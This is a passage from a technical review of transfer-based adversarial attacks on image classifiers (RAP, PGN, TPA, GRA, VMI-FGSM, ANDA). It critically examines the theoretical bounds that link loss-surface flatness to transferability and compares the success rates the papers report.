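Qin and colleagues tested radii from 2/255 to 20/255, found that larger ones generally worked better, and settled on 12/255 or 16/255. RAP thus does well at a radius where it cannot achieve its stated goal of worst-case flatness, so such flatness is unlikely to explain its success.

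### Penalizing Gradient Norm

Ge and colleagues penalise steepness directly. The objective of their attack, PGN, is the loss minus λ times the largest gradient in the neighbourhood:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} \left[ L(x', y) - \lambda \cdot \max_{\|z-x'\|_\infty \leq \zeta} \|\nabla L(z, y)\|_2 \right]$$

They chose the largest gradient because an average can miss a steep place. Finding the largest gradient is impractical, so in a first experiment they picked one random point at each step and penalised the gradient there. They made the images on Inception-v3 and tested them on seven other models. The penalty raised average success by 5.3 percentage points for I-FGSM and by 7.2 for MI-FGSM.

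Ge and colleagues regard this as strong support for the assumption that flat surroundings improve transfer. But the experiment compares success rates with and without a penalty, and the penalty may change more than flatness. Computing gradients at a random point also changes the attack. In a later test, they penalised the gradient without using random points. Average success on six target models then rose from 17.4% to 20.4% for I-FGSM and from 33.9% to 37.7% for MI-FGSM. The sets of target models differ slightly, but the smaller gains suggest that part of the original improvement came from the random point.

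### Why each sample costs two gradients

To follow the penalised objective uphill, the attacker needs the gradient of a gradient's length. Let g be the gradient of the loss at a random neighbour z, and H the Hessian there. Ge and colleagues replace the loss at the adversarial image with the loss at z, and the largest gradient with g. The direction to follow is then

$$\nabla\left(L(z) - \lambda\|g\|_2\right) = g - \lambda H \frac{g}{\|g\|_2} = g + \lambda H v, \qquad v = -\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

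The Hessian of a 299-by-299 colour image has about 72 billion entries, but the formula needs only its product with the single direction v. That product is the rate at which the gradient changes as z moves along v, so the attacker can estimate it by moving a small distance α and computing the gradient again:

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla L(z + \alpha v) - g}{\alpha}$$

With g* for this second gradient and δ for λ/α, the direction becomes

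$$g + \lambda \cdot \frac{g^* - g}{\alpha} = (1 - \delta)\, g + \delta\, g^*$$

The attack therefore computes a gradient at a random neighbour, takes a small step that lowers the loss, computes a second gradient there, and mixes the two. Transfer was best at δ = 0.5, which gives both gradients equal weight.

On the round hill with the loss 10 − 2d², the gradient at d = 0.5 is −2, so downhill is to the right. After a step of 0.1 downhill, the gradient is −2.4. The average of the two, −2.2, pulls the image towards the top more strongly than the first gradient alone. Where a slope gets steeper on the way up, the second gradient is weaker than the first, so the average pulls less. The penalty thus favours directions in which the climb levels off over those in which it gets steeper.

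PGN takes twenty samples before each of ten outer steps and computes 400 gradients per image. Ge and colleagues timed it at 30 seconds for a batch of ten images, compared with 207 seconds for RAP. They also tested the shortcut against direct computation of the second derivatives, using I-FGSM on 1,000 images. Direct computation took 470 seconds, compared with 96 seconds for the shortcut, and used almost five times as much memory. The success rate on Inception-v4 was 39.2% with direct computation, 37.9% with the shortcut and 27.8% without a penalty.

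The length of the small step is puzzling. Ge and colleagues set α to 1.6/255, and a movement of that total length changes a typical pixel value by only about 0.003 levels. Their printed algorithm makes the movement even smaller, because it divides the gradient by the sum of its absolute values instead of by its length. The gradients at two points this close should be almost identical. Yet when they reduced α to 0.0001, success on Inception-v4 fell from 91.6% to 86.4%, so the step they actually used is probably larger than the formulas imply.

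PGN has a worst-case objective, but the finished attack does not search for the largest gradient. It averages over random points, which are very unlikely to include the worst one. This mismatch may be why Qiu and colleagues classified PGN differently in the two versions of their paper. The derivation also assumes a small neighbourhood, but the radius that worked best on normally trained models was 48/255, three times the perturbation budget.

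Sampling seems to matter more than the penalty. On six target models, the penalty without random points raised MI-FGSM from 33.9% to 37.7%, while the complete attack with twenty random points reached an average of 72.8%.

### Loss-surface plots

Most papers on these attacks support their claims about flatness with plots of the loss around finished adversarial images. Ge and colleagues sample two random directions, each with one normally distributed number for every pixel value. They add multiples of both to the adversarial image and plot the surrogate's loss as a surface over the two multiples. Qin and colleagues move along one direction at a time, plot the change in loss, and average the curve over 20 random directions. Niu and colleagues use two directions and average the loss over 32 adversarial images.

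The horizontal scales of the plots are not always comparable. Qin and colleagues normalize each direction to length 1, so adding 10 times the direction to an image changes a typical pixel value by about 5 levels. Ge and colleagues do not mention normalizing, and without it, adding the direction once would change a typical pixel value by its full range.

In Niu and colleagues' plots, MI-FGSM's images sit on a high, narrow peak. Random sampling gives a flatter surface, and PGN gives an even flatter one, but with a lower maximum. The surface for GGS is also flat and reaches a higher loss than PGN's. These plots are the basis for their view that earlier sampling methods explore too much.

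A plot along two directions shows very little of a space with 268,203 dimensions. Suppose the loss falls with the square of the distance along any of 100 steep directions, dropping by 10 at a distance of 1, and does not change along the rest. Moving the image a distance of 1 in a random direction then lowers the loss by only about 0.004 on average, and a drop of 10 would require moving about 52 times as far. A plot that covers a short distance would therefore look flat even if the image is on a narrow ridge.

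The expected curvature along a random direction is the trace of the Hessian divided by the number of dimensions. Upward and downward curvature cancel in the trace, so a surface that bends sharply up in some directions and sharply down in others can look flat. Averaging over many random directions, as Qin and colleagues do, gives a better estimate of this mean curvature but does not identify the steepest direction.

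The plots also favour attacks that average gradients over random neighbours, because these attacks raise the loss at random neighbours, and that is the loss the plots show. A flat plot confirms that the optimisation worked, but it is weak evidence that the loss around the image is flat in the directions that separate two models. RAP works on steep directions found by gradient descent, and a random direction is unlikely to be close to any of them.

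Averaging over images hides other differences. The loss has no upper limit, so if sixteen images have a loss of 20 and sixteen have a loss of 0.1, the average is about 10, even though the surrogate still classifies half of them correctly. Plots of single images avoid this but depend on which images the researchers choose. The larger set that Ge and colleagues show has five images, and for three of them PGN transferred while the other attacks failed.

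Niu and colleagues also plotted the loss of the same images on models other than the surrogate, where GGS had the highest surface. These plots are closer to what the attacker cares about, but the height at the centre is the target model's loss on the adversarial image itself, so it mostly repeats the success rates.

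## Whether flatness explains transfer

Several groups have tried to prove that flat surroundings help an adversarial image to transfer, and do not merely accompany whatever does help. Their argument has three steps:

1. The target's loss at the adversarial image equals the surrogate's loss minus the gap between the two.
2. The flatter the surrogate's loss around the image, the smaller the gap.
3. So images with a high surrogate loss and flat surroundings also have a high loss on the target.

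Step 1 is true by definition, but it can mislead because the surrogate's loss and the gap are not independent. If an attack raises the surrogate's loss from 5 to 15 while the target's loss stays at 2, the gap grows from 3 to 13, but the attack is no less effective against the target. The unaltered photograph usually has a gap close to zero, and it fools neither model. A smaller gap therefore indicates a better attack only among images with the same surrogate loss.

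A higher target loss also does not always mean a wrong answer. If the loss is below 0.69, the target still gives the true class more than half the probability and so classifies the image correctly. With 1,000 classes, only a loss above 6.9 guarantees a mistake. But the main dispute is about step 2.

### A bound with three terms per order

In the rewritten version of their paper, *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness*, Qiu and colleagues offer a proof of step 2. Let $L_S$ be the surrogate's loss, $L_T$ the target's loss, and D their difference, $L_T - L_S$. The proof starts at the original photograph x and uses a Taylor series, which reconstructs a function at one point from its derivatives at another, to find the difference at the adversarial image x + δ:

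$$D(x+\delta) = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n!}\, \nabla^n D(x)[\delta, \ldots, \delta]$$

The term for n = 0 is the difference between the two losses at the photograph. The term for n = 1 uses the difference between their gradients, the term for n = 2 the difference between their Hessians, and so on. To bring in flatness, Qiu and colleagues compare each derivative at x with the same derivative at a random neighbour z:

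$$\nabla^n D(x) = \left[\nabla^n L_T(x) - \nabla^n L_T(z)\right] + \left[\nabla^n L_T(z) - \nabla^n L_S(z)\right] + \left[\nabla^n L_S(z) - \nabla^n L_S(x)\right]$$

The quantities at z cancel, so the equation is exact. The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes, and averaging over z gives the bound:

$$|D(x+\delta)| \leq \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \frac{\|\delta\|^n}{n!} \left[\bar{R}_S^{(n)}(x) + C_n(x) + \bar{R}_T^{(n)}(x)\right]$$

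Here $\bar{R}_S^{(n)}$ and $\bar{R}_T^{(n)}$ are the average-case flatness of order n on the surrogate and on the target, and $C_n$ is how much the two models' n-th derivatives differ on average. Qiu and colleagues argue that an attacker without access to the target can control only the surrogate's flatness, and that improving it is "necessary and sufficient" for better transfer in practice.

The bound does not support calling flatness necessary or sufficient for a small gap. Flatness is not necessary because the gap between two identical models is zero everywhere, however steep the loss. It is also not sufficient. If the surrogate's loss is 8 throughout the neighbourhood and the target's is 0, the surrogate is perfectly flat but the gap is 8, all of it from the disagreement term $C_0$.

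Flatness also enters the bound only because the proof goes through z. If it didn't, each bracket would contain only the size of $\nabla^n D(x)$, and the resulting bound would be at least as tight without involving flatness.

### The photograph as the centre

A more serious problem is that x is the original photograph, so all three terms describe the photograph's surroundings, which no attack can change. Suppose two attacks alter the same photograph by the same total amount, but one ends on a sharp peak and the other on a plateau. The bound is the same for both, so it gives no reason to prefer the plateau. In their experiments, Qiu and colleagues measure flatness around the finished adversarial image, but that flatness does not appear in the theorem.

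They also conclude that zeroth-order flatness, the change in the loss itself, matters most, because the factor $\|\delta\|^n/n!$ shrinks quickly when the perturbation is much smaller than 1. But if every value of a 299-by-299 colour image changes by 16/255, the Euclidean length of the perturbation is

$$\frac{16}{255} \times \sqrt{268{,}203} \approx 32$$

The factor is then 1 for n = 0, about 32 for n = 1 and about 528 for n = 2. It peaks at around nine trillion near n = 32 and stays above 1 up to n = 85.

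The factors alone don't determine which order dominates, because only the product of each factor and its derivative matters. If the perturbation is measured by its largest change to any pixel value, 0.063, the factors shrink quickly, but the inequality then uses the sum of the gradient's absolute values instead of its Euclidean length, and that sum can be 518 times as large. The factors also depend on the units. Changing the pixel scale from 0–1 to 0–255 makes the perturbation 255 times as long and the gradient 1/255 as long.

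The measurements of Qiu and colleagues allow a rough check, if their gradients refer to a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Around PGN's images on ResNet-50, the loss changed by 2.93 on average and the gradient by 0.37. Multiplying the change in the gradient by a length of 32 gives a first-order contribution of about 12, four times the change in the loss. The first-order contribution is larger than the change in the loss for six of the eleven attacks they measured.

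### The adversarial image as the centre

The bound is easy to repair by centring it on the adversarial image x′. Then δ is zero, all the higher orders disappear, and the proof no longer needs a Taylor series:

$$|L_T(x') - L_S(x')| \leq \bar{R}_S^{(0)}(x') + C_0(x') + \bar{R}_T^{(0)}(x')$$

This bound holds for perturbations of any size, and an attack can now change its first term. It also supports the advice of Qiu and colleagues to concentrate on changes in the loss, without relying on their argument about higher orders. But the bound is tightest when the neighbourhood has a radius of zero, because both flatness terms then vanish and the two sides are equal.

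A version that keeps the signs is more informative. The target's loss at x′ is at least its average over the neighbours minus $\bar{R}_T^{(0)}$, and that average is at least the surrogate's average minus $C_0$:

$$L_T(x') \geq \mathbb{E}_z\left[L_S(z)\right] - C_0(x') - \bar{R}_T^{(0)}(x')$$

In this version, the guarantee includes the surrogate's average loss over the neighbourhood but no term for the surrogate's flatness. A tall peak and a low plateau with the same average loss therefore have the same guarantee, provided the other two terms are equal. Flatness helps only by raising the loss at neighbouring points.

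The other two terms depend on the target and may grow as the attack moves the image to flatter surroundings, so the bound does not prove that flatness helps without an assumption that rules this out. It is enough to assume that the target's loss is a shifted copy of the surrogate's, as in the example with three hills, so that $L_T(z) = L_S(z+s)$ for some shift s. The disagreement at z is then $|L_S(z+s) - L_S(z)|$, a change in the surrogate's loss over a short distance. Flattening a wide enough region makes it small. If the target instead lacks the hill altogether, the disagreement is about as large as the hill is high, and flattening the hill does not reduce it.

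According to *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (2025), Yang and colleagues showed in 2021 that a lower bound on transfer depends on how similar the models' gradients are, as well as on how smooth the models are. An attacker can make a surrogate smoother but cannot check how similar its gradients are to those of an unknown target.

### Flatness and success across eleven attacks

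Qiu and colleagues say their measurements confirm a strong correlation between flatness and transfer. They report both for eleven attacks, so the two rankings can be compared. A rank correlation of 1 means that flatter attacks always transfer better, and 0 means no relation. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the target, the correlation is 0.63 when flatness is measured by the average change in loss and about 0.26 when it is measured by the average change in gradient. With the two models swapped, the correlation for the change in loss is 0.48.

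Much of the mismatch comes from TPA. On ResNet-50, it had the fourth-flattest surroundings of the eleven attacks but the lowest success rate on Inception-v3, 60.5%. Without TPA, the correlation rises from 0.63 to 0.87.

However, the result for TPA is uncertain. *Transferability Bound Theory* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduced TPA, reports 98.7% for the same pair of models. Fan and colleagues used 10,000 random ImageNet images, twenty steps and ten samples per step, while Qiu and colleagues used the 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images, ten steps and twenty samples per step. The number of steps is unlikely to explain the difference in results, because going from ten steps to twenty raised TPA's success on DenseNet-121 only from 99.1% to 99.7% in Fan and colleagues' tests.

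Their figures are also higher for other attacks, by 18 points for MI-FGSM and 24 for RAP, but the difference for TPA is 38 points. If the original figure is more accurate, TPA's images are among the best examples of flat images that transfer well, rather than an exception.

### A bound that includes curvature

Fan and colleagues themselves doubt that flatness is enough. With x′ = x + δ, they bound the squared difference between the two losses, averaged over images:

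$$\mathbb{E}[D(x')^2] \leq \mathbb{E}\left[D(x)^2 + C\|\delta\|^2\|\nabla D(x)\|^2\right] + (1+C)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\|\delta\|^2\|\nabla L_S(x')\|^2\right] + 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\|\delta\|^2 \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial^2 L_S(x')}{\partial x_i^2}\right|\right]$$

The constant C is at most 1. The first part measures how much the two models differ on the original photographs, and the second and third are the steepness and curvature of the surrogate's loss at the adversarial image. Fan and colleagues equate flatness with a small gradient and conclude that a flat image may still transfer badly if the curvature is high. They illustrate this with sin(x²). At its peak near x = 1.25, the gradient is zero but the second derivative is about −6.3.

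This conclusion depends on measuring flatness at a single point. The peak of sin(x²) is not flat under definitions that cover a neighbourhood, because the slope quickly steepens on both sides. TPA penalises the average length of the gradient at random points around the image, so it also favours flat surroundings. In practice, the method conflicts with other research less than its theory suggests.

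Qiu and colleagues object that this analysis covers only first-order flatness, and that it led to the false conclusion that flatness hardly matters. Neither criticism is accurate. The bound has a second-order part, and Fan and colleagues conclude only that flatness does not guarantee transfer.

The proof has other weaknesses. To remove the target's unknown gradient at adversarial images, Fan and colleagues use a change of variables that relates it to gradients at the original photographs:

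$$\int p(x+\delta)\, g(x+\delta)\, dx = \int p(x)\, g(x)\, dx$$

Here p is the distribution of natural images, and g is the difference between the two models' squared gradient lengths. The equation holds if δ is the same for every image, but an attack computes a different δ for each one.

They also assume that the surrogate is a ReLU network, whose layers are linear except that they set negative values to zero, and infer that the second derivative of its predicted probability F is zero. In one dimension this would give

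$$(\log F)'' = \frac{F''}{F} - \left(\frac{F'}{F}\right)^2 = -\left((\log F)'\right)^2$$

The curvature part of the bound would then contain the same squared gradient as the steepness part, so a flat image could not have high curvature. But in a ReLU network, only the scores are piecewise linear, not the probabilities that the last layer computes from them. With this correction, the second derivative of log F is still never positive, as the proof requires, and curvature is again separate from steepness.

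However, the last step of the theorem is wrong. Under that step, the target's squared loss is at least the surrogate's squared loss minus the bound. If the surrogate's loss is 10, the target's is 5 and the bound is 25, the target's squared loss would have to be at least 75, but it is 25.

The theorem also requires a small perturbation. Fan and colleagues reply that attacks proceed in small steps, for which the approximation is accurate. But the proof compares the original photograph with the final adversarial image, and taking small steps doesn't reduce the distance between the two.

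Their experiments suggest that a moderate penalty helps. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 8/255, success rose and then fell as they increased the weight of the gradient penalty from 0.1 to 10. They attribute the fall to a heavy penalty outweighing the surrogate's loss. At a weight of 5 and the usual budget, TPA fooled the transformers ViT and Swin with 93.5% and 91.0% of its images, compared with 62.6% and 60.8% for RAP. None of these tests compares images with equal gradients but different curvature, although the theory predicts that such images transfer differently.

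### Flatness over several surrogates

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, extend the work on RAP with a result from learning theory called a PAC-Bayes bound. They treat the attacker's K surrogates as independent draws from one distribution of models and the target as a draw from another. Their example of why the two distributions differ is a ResNet-50 surrogate and a vision transformer as the target. The loss now measures how badly the attack fails, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the simplest version,

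$$\text{failure}_T(x') \leq \max_{\|e\|_2 \leq \rho} \text{failure}_K(x'+e) + M + \text{confidence term}$$

The first term on the right is the worst average failure on the K surrogates at any point within distance ρ of the adversarial image. M is the largest difference between the average failures on the two distributions, over all altered images that do well enough on the surrogates.

Flatness has a narrower role here than in step 2. It helps the attack generalise from the K surrogates to other models in the same distribution. The difference between a convolutional network and a transformer is part of M, which does not shrink when the loss around the image becomes flatter. The attacker can try to reduce M by choosing surrogates with different weaknesses. Zheng and colleagues' attack, DRAP, does this and computes a separate reverse perturbation for each surrogate. They tested it against 23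 other attacks, using the ImageNet-compatible images and CIFAR-10, and found that both flatness and diversity improved transfer.

The confidence term limits what the bound can guarantee. Leaving out smaller terms, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\frac{d}{2}\ln\left(1 + \gamma^2/\rho^2\right)}{2(K-1)}}$$

where d is the number of pixel values and γ the perturbation budget. With 268,203 values, ten surrogates and ρ equal to γ, the term is about 72, although the failure cannot exceed 1. Bringing it below 1 would take about 47,000 surrogates. A larger ρ makes the term smaller, but it also widens the search for the worst neighbour. With one surrogate, the formula divides by zero. The theory gives a reason to combine flatness with diverse surrogates, but it guarantees nothing about an attack on a single one.

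### Deceptive flatness

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, accept that flatness helps but argue that existing attacks can find the wrong kind. They say RAP may settle in a poor region if its search radius is too small, while PGN may settle on a small flat patch surrounded by steep loss, which they call "deceptive flatness". To address both problems, they propose a penalty Ψ that gives equal weight to the largest nearby drop in loss and the largest nearby gradient multiplied by the radius.

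Written in terms of ordinary loss, their guarantee is

$$\mathbb{E}_z\left[L_T(z)\right] \geq L_S(x') - \Psi(x') - \sup_z |L_T(z) - L_S(z)|$$

The last term is the largest disagreement between the two models in the neighbourhood. As in the repaired bound of Qiu and colleagues, reducing Ψ helps only if it does not also increase this disagreement. The guarantee also covers the target's average loss at neighbours of the adversarial image, not its loss at the image itself. There, the target's loss is at least the surrogate's loss minus the disagreement at that point, and this bound has no flatness term.

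Zhang and colleagues also assume that an image has a higher success rate on models where its loss is higher. They support this with results from MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM, a related momentum attack, on seven models. The assumption is reasonable, but it connects a target model's loss with its mistakes and does not involve flatness.

Their attack, AFA, does transfer better than PGN in tests. Images made on Inception-v3 fooled Inception-v4 95.2% of the time and the transformer ViT-B/16 56.7% of the time, compared with 90.5% and 50.7% for PGN. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the advantage on ViT-B/16 was only one percentage point, 48.7% against 47.7%. But AFA computes four gradients per sample to PGN's two, and it also chooses its samples differently.

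Another of their experiments suggests that the flatness penalty is not responsible for the gain. The update that follows from their objective is

$$g_0 + \lambda\left[\tfrac{1}{2}(g_1 - g_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(g_3 - g_2)\right]$$

where $g_0$ is the gradient at a sample and the other three are gradients at points close to it. This version did much worse than one that simply adds $g_1 + g_2 + g_3$ to the formula. Zhang and colleagues say that the added gradients keep the update pointing uphill. But they set λ to half the step size, about 0.003, so the flatness penalty changes the weight of each gradient by less than 0.2%. The finished attack is practically a sum of four gradients, and its success is better evidence for adding nearby gradients than for avoiding deceptive flatness.

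### Changing flatness at a fixed height

The underlying assumption, which Ge and colleagues state in testable form, is that, of two adversarial images made from the same photograph, the one with the smaller maximum gradient nearby tends to transfer better. But their experiment did not hold the value of the loss fixed, and neither did Fan and colleagues' tests of different penalty weights or Qiu and colleagues' comparison of eleven attacks.

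A better test would compare images with the same surrogate loss and the same total perturbation. An attacker could run an ordinary attack until the loss reaches 10, then search among images with that loss for one where the loss is flat nearby and one where it is steep. A difference in transfer between the two would be much stronger evidence that flatness matters.

Even this would not settle why it matters, because flattening the surroundings of a peak at a fixed height also raises the average loss of its neighbours. Separating the two explanations takes a third image:

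| Image | Surrogate loss at the image | Average loss of neighbours | Average change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 1 |

If only the loss at the image matters, A and B will transfer equally well and C will do worse. If the neighbours' average loss matters, as the repaired bound suggests, B will do best, and A and C will be equal. If flatness itself matters, B and C will be equal and A will do worst.

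Researchers would also need to flatten the loss around the adversarial example in more than one way, for example with a gradient penalty and with a search for the worst neighbour. Either method might also change something else about the perturbation, such as its spatial pattern, and that change could be what improves transfer. If transfer depends on flatness in the same way under both methods, a side effect is less likely to be the cause.

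The benefit of flattening should also depend on the target. If models differ mainly by shifts in the loss, as in the example with three hills, flattening a wider region should help more on a distant target, such as a vision transformer, than on a model similar to the surrogate. If the distant target instead lacks the surrogate's hills, flattening them should make little difference.

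## Averaging gradients over random nearby points

The repaired bound of Qiu and colleagues depends on the surrogate's average loss over the neighbourhood of the adversarial image, and an attacker can raise that average directly. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) proposes doing this by averaging the gradients at randomly perturbed copies of the image. It argues that small-scale oscillations in the surrogate's loss harm transfer, and that averaging suppresses them.

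### The smoothed loss

Let p be random noise and define the smoothed loss at x as the average loss over the noisy copies of x:

$$\bar{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_p\left[L(x+p,\,y)\right]$$

The distribution of p does not depend on x, so moving x moves all its neighbours by the same amount. The slope of the average is therefore the average of the slopes:

$$\nabla \bar{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_p\left[\nabla L(x+p,\,y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla L(x+p_i,\,y) = \bar{g}(x)$$

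The average over N random neighbours thus estimates the gradient of the smoothed loss, not the gradient of the loss itself. The estimate is right on average, and because the samples are independent, its expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar{g}(x) - \nabla\bar{L}(x)\|^2 = \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla L(x+p,y) - \nabla\bar{L}(x)\|^2$$

The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, N. With 20 samples, the error is 22% of what it is with one, and halving it takes 80 samples in total.

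The choice of noise seems to matter little. *Direction-Aggregated Attack for Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2021) describes a related attack that performed equally well with Gaussian and with uniform noise. The width of the noise matters more. With a single input and uniform noise of radius ζ, the smoothed gradient is

$$\bar{L}'(x) = \frac{L(x+\zeta) - L(x-\zeta)}{2\zeta}$$

so it can change no faster than the steepest slope of the loss divided by ζ. *The Ultimate Combo* (2023) proves a bound of this kind for Gaussian noise and for other smooth distributions. The wider the noise, the more slowly the gradient can change, which should make the gradients of successive outer steps more consistent.

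### What smoothing does to a peak

Take a broad hill covered in ripples, with the loss 10 − 2x² + cos(20πx). The ripples create a local maximum about every 0.1, and their slope reaches 63, while the slope of the hill at x = 1 is only 4. An attack that follows the raw gradient stops on the nearest ripple. Averaging over uniform noise of radius ζ gives

$$\bar{L}(x) = 10 - 2x^2 - \tfrac{2}{3}\zeta^2 + \frac{\sin(20\pi\zeta)}{20\pi\zeta}\cos(20\pi x)$$

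At ζ = 0.5 the ripples cancel completely, and the top of the hill drops by only 0.17 from its height of 10. At ζ = 2 the ripples are still absent, but the top drops to 7.3.

This drop doesn't reduce the raw loss the attacker reaches, because the maximum stays at x = 0, where the raw loss is 11, ripple included. Smoothing lowers the loss reached only when it moves the maximum, as it does on a lopsided peak like the earlier one for RAP, which has a height of 10 and slopes of 10 on the left and 2 on the right. The smoothed gradient is zero where the losses at the two ends of the neighbourhood are equal, which is 2ζ/3 to the right of the peak. The attack therefore ends at a loss of 9.6 with ζ = 0.3 and 8 with ζ = 1.5. More samples would only locate that point more precisely.

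### Plain random sampling and variance tuning

The simplest attack of this type, which Niu and colleagues use as their baseline, is MI-FGSM with $\bar{g}(x_t)$ in place of the gradient at the current image. It fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, with 97.3% of its images, compared with 99.8% for MI-FGSM. On eight other models, it more than doubled the average success rate, from 28.6% to 63.7%.

An earlier and more elaborate method is VMI-FGSM, which Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, based on variance reduction in stochastic gradient descent. They define the "gradient variance" of an image as the difference between the average gradient nearby and the gradient at the image itself:

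$$V(x_t) = \bar{g}(x_t) - \nabla L(x_t, y)$$

This is a vector and not a variance in the statistical sense. Each outer step adds the correction from the previous step to the current gradient:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla L(x_t, y) + V(x_{t-1})}{\|\nabla L(x_t, y) + V(x_{t-1})\|_1}$$

The correction has to come from the previous step, because the current step's correction would cancel the raw gradient and leave plain random sampling. In their review, Wang and colleagues print the rule with the current step's correction, but the original algorithm uses the previous step's.

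With the delay, the numerator equals the previous step's average gradient plus the latest change in the raw gradient:

$$\nabla L(x_t) + V(x_{t-1}) = \bar{g}(x_{t-1}) + \left[\nabla L(x_t) - \nabla L(x_{t-1})\right]$$

At the usual setting of μ = 1, momentum adds these terms up, and most of the raw gradients cancel. If the denominators were all equal, the running total would be

$$g_{t+1} \propto \nabla L(x_t) + \sum_{s=0}^{t-1} \bar{g}(x_s)$$

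VMI-FGSM therefore relies mostly on raw gradients early in the attack, and its first step is identical to that of MI-FGSM. Late in the attack, it follows nearly the same direction as plain random sampling.

Wang and He made images on Inception-v3 and tested them on six other models. VMI-FGSM raised success on Inception-v4 from 43.6% to 71.7%, and on an adversarially trained Inception-v3 from 13.1% to 32.8%. In tests by Niu and colleagues, however, VMI-FGSM averaged 48.1% on the eight other models, well below the 63.7% for plain random sampling. This may be because it relies on raw gradients in the first few steps, each of which uses a tenth of the budget, or because it samples within a smaller radius.

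### Gradient relevance

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Gradient Relevance Attack*, objected that a correction from the previous step is out of date. Their attack, GRA, samples around the current image and mixes the average gradient with the raw one according to their cosine similarity s:

$$W_t = s_t \cdot \nabla L(x_t, y) + (1 - s_t) \cdot \bar{g}(x_t)$$

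The attack mostly follows the raw gradient when the two gradients agree, and gives more weight to the average when they differ. Zhu and colleagues trust the average more because it draws on many points. $W_t$ then replaces the gradient in the momentum formula. Zhu and colleagues also tried computing a separate similarity for every sample, which did slightly worse.

This mixture filters noise less well than the plain average. In the earlier constructed case, where every gradient has a common part of length 1 and a separate random part of length 3, the average of twenty samples has a similarity of 0.83 to the common part. GRA's mixture reaches only 0.73 because the raw gradient adds its own random part. If the weighting helps, the raw gradient at the current image must contain something useful that the average lacks, such as the direction of a nearby peak.

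GRA's other component addresses changes in the sign of the update between steps. Zhu and colleagues found that five existing attacks changed pixel values by only 10 to 11 levels on average, although ten steps of 1.6 levels could have changed them by 16. An average change of 10.5 would result if about 1.7 of the ten steps went the opposite way. They also report that more than half of the signs were still changing at the end of an attack. Such frequent reversals must come late, because a pixel that changed direction at random throughout would end only about 4 levels from its starting value.

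To reduce this oscillation, GRA gives every pixel value its own step size. The multiplier M starts at 1/η and shrinks by a factor of η, usually 0.94, whenever the sign of the accumulated gradient g changes:

$$M_{t+1} = \begin{cases} M_t & \text{if } \text{sign}(g_{t+1}) = \text{sign}(g_t) \\ \eta \cdot M_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}\left\{x_t + \alpha \cdot M_{t+1} \cdot \text{sign}(g_{t+1})\right\}$$

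Since g starts at zero, the first step counts as a change and brings M to 1. After four reversals, a pixel's step shrinks from 1.6 levels to 1.25. The damping seems to be a refinement rather than the source of GRA's success. When Zhu and colleagues changed η from 0.5 to 1, the value at which there is no damping, average success varied by about five points on normally trained models and two on adversarially trained ones.

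In tests by Niu and colleagues, GRA had an average success rate of 70.5% on the eight other models, about seven percentage points higher than plain random sampling. The comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from GRA's weighting, because GRA also damps its steps and samples from a wider neighbourhood.

### A distribution over perturbations

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Transferable Adversarial Attacks via Ensembled Asymptotically Normal Distribution Learning*, treat the sampled gradients as data about a distribution of possible perturbations. Their attack, ANDA, obtains its neighbours by shifting the image at random instead of adding noise to the pixels. It keeps the mean of all the gradients so far, n per step, and moves along its sign:

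$$\bar{\delta}_{t+1} = \frac{t\,n\,\bar{\delta}_t + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla L(\text{shift}_i(x_t),\, y)}{(t+1)\,n}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}\left\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\bar{\delta}_{t+1})\right\}$$

The attack also stores each gradient's deviation from the running mean in a matrix D. After T steps, it describes the perturbations with a Gaussian distribution of mean $\bar{\delta}_T$ and covariance $DD^{\top}/(nT-1)$. The attacker can draw any number of perturbations from this distribution or keep the image from the last step.

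ANDA doesn't use the covariance when it makes only one adversarial image. The mean of the gradients has the same sign as their sum, so in this case ANDA is equivalent to momentum with μ = 1 applied to gradients at shifted images, without dividing each gradient by its size. Its success with single images is therefore evidence that averaging helps, but not that fitting a distribution does. The images ANDA makes by sampling from the distribution also vary little, because they share the first T − 1 steps and differ only in the last. When T is 10, a pixel value can differ by at most 3.2 levels between any two of them.

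The case for a Gaussian shape is also weak. Fang and colleagues rely on results about stochastic gradient descent close to an optimum, where its iterates settle into a Gaussian distribution. They ran 300 steps on three images and plotted the gradients with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional data to two dimensions. But t-SNE distorts distances, so gradients that form a round cloud in the plot may not be Gaussian in the original space. A variant called MultiANDA repeats the procedure from several randomly perturbed starting images and averages the resulting means, so the attack uses gradients from more than one region.

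### How many samples, and how far away

Niu and colleagues varied the number of inner samples for VMI-FGSM, GRA, PGN and their own method, and measured average success on nine models, including the surrogate. All four attacks improved most over the first 15 samples, and all but VMI-FGSM kept improving after that. The researchers chose 20 samples, partly to limit computation. PGN, which computes two gradients per sample, processed 2.6 images per second with 20 samples and 1.3 with 40.

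The original papers report similar results. Wang and He found that VMI-FGSM improved only slowly beyond 20 samples. When Zhu and colleagues raised GRA's samples from 5 to 20, the attack's success rate rose from 78.1% to 87.1% on Inception-v4 and from 24.8% to 39.8% on an adversarially trained model. Beyond 20 samples, the success rate levelled off on normally trained models but was still rising past 50 samples on adversarially trained ones.

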